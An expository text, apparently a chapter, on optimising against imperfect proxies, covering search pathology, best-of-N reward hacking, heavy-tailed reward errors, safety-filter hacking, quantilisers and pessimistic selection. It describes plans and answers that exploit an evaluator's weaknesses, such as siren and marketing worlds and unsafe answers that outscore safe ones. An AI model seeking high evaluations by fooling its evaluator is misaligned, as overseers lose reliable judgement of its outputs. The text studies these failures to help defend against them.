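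Sampling has the opposite weakness. If each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, a sampled story is free of errors only about once in 38,000 attempts, while the most probable story has none. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the chance of an error-free sample as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word contains an error. Despite this weakness, the paper advises against seeking the most probable output for long texts, because it tends to be flat and repetitive.

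### Looking further ahead in games

Game programs look several moves ahead, score the positions they reach and assume that each player will choose the best move according to those scores. Alpha-beta search does this without examining every position. Suppose a program has found that move P leads to a position worth at least 3, whatever the opponent replies. It then tries move Q, and the first reply it examines leads to a position worth 2. The opponent can hold Q to 2 or less, so the program can skip the other replies to Q. Alpha-beta always finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would choose, if the scores are correct.

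When the evaluation is learned, the guarantee covers only its scores. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random. Researchers call this effect search pathology.

A simple model of a two-player game shows how looking further ahead can make a program's verdict less reliable. Suppose each player always has two moves and every position is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses. If 38.2% of positions are lost, independently of each other, this share stays the same at every depth. Suppose also that the program's evaluation is wrong for 10% of positions at any depth. Its verdict on the current position is then wrong 10% of the time if it evaluates that position directly, 11.7% if it looks one move ahead,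 14.1% for two moves and 25.4% for six. A position is lost only if both moves fail, so a single wrong evaluation can make a lost position look won, and the error rate grows with each step back to the root.

This effect disappears if the evaluation's accuracy improves enough with depth. In the example, an error rate of 3% six moves ahead would produce a wrong verdict 9.6% of the time, about as often as with no search. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that real evaluations do improve with depth, because a balanced position tends to lead to clearly won or lost ones, which are harder to misjudge. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program play worse with the function that detected wins only at the very end of the game, but not with the one that detected them at various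 depths.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) compared the proposed causes in *When is it better not to look ahead?*. According to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), the effect is strongest when players have many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the evaluation has few distinct levels. It is uncommon in real games, though it occurs in parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah. It also affects pathfinding planners that look a limited distance ahead, and *Thinking Too Much* calls it a practical problem there. That paper cites conflicting evidence on how to prevent it. One study found that admissible heuristics prevent the effect, while another found that overestimating heuristics prevent it in the 8-puzzle.

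### Plans that only look good

In translation and games, the harmful outputs scored well by accident. *Siren Worlds and the Perils of Over-Optimised Search* (Stuart Armstrong, 2014) considers plans that score well because they suit the evaluator's weaknesses. Armstrong imagines people using a powerful program to search through possible futures, each of which they can inspect only in a limited way. A "siren world" is a future that a hostile designer has made attractive to inspectors while hiding something terrible. "Marketing worlds" can arise without a hostile designer, because a future that devotes all its resources to looking good can outscore one that devotes some of them to being good. A search for the highest score therefore tends to find the first kind.

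Armstrong's remedy is to search less and accept a future that is good enough. Suppose 1,000 good plans score between 90 and 95, one harmful plan scores 99, and no other plan scores above 90. A search for the highest score always returns the harmful plan, while a random draw from the plans above 90 has a 1 in 1,001 chance of returning it. But if another 10,000 harmful plans scored above 90, the draw would have about a 10 in 11 chance of returning a harmful one. The remedy therefore requires good plans to outnumber harmful ones above the threshold, which nobody can check from the scores alone.

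The argument also assumes that the search can reach such plans. A planner that chooses from five fixed routes can't construct a new one that exploits its cost function. A language model that writes 100 answers will rarely include a deceptive one if only one in a million of its outputs is deceptive. The danger grows with the range of plans and the amount of search.

Alex Turner (2022), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* against having a planner search for plans that an evaluator will rate highly. He compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and a cleverer child will find more of them. Turner concludes that making the evaluator more robust is a losing strategy if the planner is aiming for a high evaluation.

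One could object that the first child also has to compare plans, and that this inner comparison will have errors too. Turner answers that a child who values hard work doesn't look for plans that would trick their own judgement, and would reject the idea of doing so. His answer describes a desirable way of planning, but it doesn't include a training method or a bound on the loss. His criticism applies directly to exact search and best-of-N, which do return whatever scores highest.

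### How much of a high score is real

A less extreme version of the problem can occur without deception. Suppose every answer has a true value R, and the proxy's score is S = R + ε, where ε is an error independent of R. If R and ε are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2.

The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner of best-of-100 has an average score of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Because the true value R and the error ε vary equally, each accounts for half of any given score on average, and the winner's true value averages 1.77. If the judge were exact, the winner's true value would average 2.51. The difference between 3.55 and 1.77 is an example of the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize.

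More selection still helps in this case, although the proxy increasingly overstates the gain. With 10,000 answers, the average score rises to 5.45 and the true value to 2.72. The beam-width limit also assumed normal errors, so a search that exceeded it still did better than a random draw.

### Rare, very large errors

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 also gets a bonus unrelated to its quality. The bonuses are far larger than any ordinary score, and they vary so much that if several answers receive one, the answer with the largest bonus gets the highest score. Answers that win this way have an average true value of 0.

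| Number of answers | True gain, normal error only | True gain with rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 answers, there is a 90% chance that none has a bonus. With 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, and selecting among them is no better than picking at random.

Heavy-tailed errors have a similar effect. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality, so it is very weak evidence of quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved that with such errors a language model can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward without becoming more useful, even if training penalises it for departing from its original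 behaviour. They also tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so the theorem describes a possible danger more than an observed one.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens for several kinds of error when true quality has an upper limit. Their analysis uses the curve Q(u), the average true quality of answers at score rank u. For example, Q(0.99) is the average quality of answers that score higher than 99% of the others. The expected true quality from best-of-N is

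V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's rank u, and it concentrates near the top rank, u = 1, as N grows. With N = 64, the winner is in about the top 1% half the time. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still make best-of-64 fail if it is inaccurate in that top 1%.

| Error in the score | True quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | rises towards the best possible |
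| Laplace (exponential tails) | levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | returns to the average of a random draw |
| Normal, but largest for bad answers | can fall below a random draw |

The result in the last row can happen without unusual errors. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed. Good answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The proxy ranks a random good answer above a random bad one 74% of the time. But a score of 6 is two standard deviations above the average for bad answers and four above the average for good ones, so bad answers outnumber good ones by more than 700 to one among scores above 6.

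### How often the curve can turn

Engineers who increase N would like to know whether a decline, once it begins, will continue. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem about this. It covers any selection method with a single strength setting, such as N, under these conditions:

- For any two scores, a stronger setting must increase the probability of the higher score relative to the lower one.
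- If p is the probability density of a score under a given setting, the derivative of log p with respect to that setting must be larger for higher scores.
- The true reward must have finite limits.

Best-of-N satisfies the first two. Its density at rank u is N uᴺ⁻¹, and the derivative of the log density with respect to N is 1/N + ln u, which increases with u. According to the theorem, the average true reward then changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, which the paper calls reward hacking.

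As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose answers in the top 1% of scores are correct, those between the 90th and 99th percentiles are wrong, those between the 50th and 90th are correct, and the rest are wrong. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ + 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

Accuracy is 41% for one answer, 63% for three, 29% for 25 and 95% for 300, so it changes direction twice even though all the conditions hold. The proof relies on a result about a fixed function but applies it to one that changes with N. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by proving the weaker claim that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q(u). If quality rises with the score and then falls near the top, V(N) has at most one peak, and engineers can stop at the first decline. In the counterexample, stopping there would mean using three answers, with an accuracy of 63%.

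### Tests on trained reward models

Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate a larger one whose scores served as the true reward. In some runs they deliberately corrupted 25% of the training labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some cases the true reward rose and then fell as N, the number of answers the proxy chose from, grew. In others the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start.

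Such failures seem to be less common with full-sized reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, all involving Python programming. With one model, accuracy peaked at two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, every increase in the number of answers made the result worse, for a total loss of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

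The obvious remedy is to limit N. Gui and colleagues used half the data to choose a limit and the other half to test it. The limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six problem cases and by 0.85 points over all 65, compared with always drawing 32 answers. A standard measure, how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, predicted the failures about as well as the new measure. Both measures require answers already known to be correct or wrong. A test with 32 answers also can't show what would happen with 1,000, because best-of-1,000 depends mainly on the top 0.1% of scores.

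Khalaf and colleagues calculate the best N from a sample of true rewards. They also consider drawing the answer at random with a softmax preference for high scores, using the same sample to set the strength of that preference. In a simulation where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers, the softmax method achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were about 50 answers to choose from.

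### A learned safety filter before the learned reward

Many systems first discard answers that a safety model classifies as harmful, then return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. If the filter were perfect, errors in the reward model could make the returned answer worse but not harmful. But a learned filter lets some harmful answers through, and the reward model may score one of them highest.

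In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) separate the two problems. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and at least 99% of the time with 500. This can happen even when both learned models have arbitrarily small average errors, as long as N, the number of candidates, is large enough.

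A simulation shows the same growth with less extreme assumptions. The filter correctly accepted 39% of answers, wrongly accepted 1%, and rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the wrongly accepted answers. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, although the filter and the mix of answers stayed the same.

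With real models the effect was smaller, and it depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues collected 714 prompts that ask for harmful content and generated 256 answers to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, and used a separate classifier to label which of the accepted answers were unsafe. That classifier is also a learned proxy, so the percentages measure disagreement between two models, not a confirmed rate of harm.

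| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 candidate | Unsafe, 256 candidates | No safe answer had passed | An unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the result for 256 candidates by cause. The filter and the answers were identical for both reward models, so the difference comes entirely from how they ranked the answers. More selection made the output less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. The Skywork trend may not continue beyond 256 candidates. The theory assumes independent answers, so it doesn't cover beam search, where the scores influence which answers the model writes.

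### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a remedy that requires no sample of true rewards. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person would normally choose. It ranks these plans by the proxy and draws at random from the top-ranked fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

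The guarantee follows from one observation. Drawing from the best fraction q can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c that is never negative,

expected c under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the base distribution.

The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, so it also covers omitted attributes, which averaging over objectives couldn't protect. But it is useful only if the base distribution is already safe. If plans drawn from the base distribution cause a disaster one time in a million, drawing from the best 1% causes one at most one time in 10,000. If the base rate is one in a hundred, the bound allows a disaster on every draw.

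Suppose the courier's base distribution is uniform over the five routes and q = 0.6. The quantiliser then draws from A, B and C, which have true costs of 22, 12 and 20. Their mean is 18, compared with 22 for the proxy's optimum and 18.2 for a uniform draw from all five routes. The expected cost of breakages is 4.8 minutes for the uniform draw and 6.7 for the quantiliser, which is within the bound of 4.8/0.6 = 8.

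The improvement over a uniform draw is small because the learned cost is a poor guide here. The quantiliser saves 2.1 minutes of driving but adds 1.9 minutes of breakages. It also returns a satisfactory route only one time in three, compared with two in five for the uniform draw. Raising the fraction to 0.8 would add D and lower the mean to 17.25, but the firm would need the true costs to know that.

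Best-of-N has a similar bound. A plan can win only if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The protection disappears if engineers keep increasing N or reducing q.

### Pessimistic selection

The damage from unusually large errors depends on how strongly the selection concentrates on a few answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the system returns answer y, and π₀(y) the probability that the model writes it. Then define

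C = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y),

where the sum runs over all answers. C is 1 if the system returns answers as often as the model writes them, and it grows with concentration. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √C × root-mean-square error under π₀.

For best-of-N with no ties, C is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average error among the chosen answers is at most 0.71 for N = 100 and 7.1 for N = 10,000. The second bound is too loose to be useful if true values lie between 0 and 1.

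Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this idea to design a selection rule that doesn't get worse as N grows. The rule maximises the expected score minus a penalty for concentration, (β/2)(C − 1), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where r̂(y) is the learned score and λ a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule discards everything below the cut-off and chooses among the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. This is pessimistic in the sense that it gives up some of the predicted reward to limit the effect of possible errors. Huang and colleagues prove that its performance is optimal in their setting, while best-of-N needs the right N and stronger assumptions about how often the model writes good answers.

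If the courier's planner scores each route by the negative of its minutes and β = 1, the cut-off is 13 minutes. A is 3 minutes below it, and B and C are each 1 minute below it, so the planner chooses A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The mean true cost is 19.6. With β = 5, every route has some chance of being chosen, and the mean falls to 18.0. The right β depends on the size of the proxy's errors, so the firm again needs some information about the true costs.

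Wachi and colleagues apply the same rule after the safety filter. If a share κ of the accepted answers is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ)),

however many candidates the model writes. With κ = 2.5% and C = 2, this is about 18%. The rule can't identify the unsafe answers, so it can't guarantee less than the share that the filter let through. It kept the system closer to that share with Beaver, where best-of-N raised the risk. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N, because the penalty also limited the effect of a reward model that was favouring safe answers.
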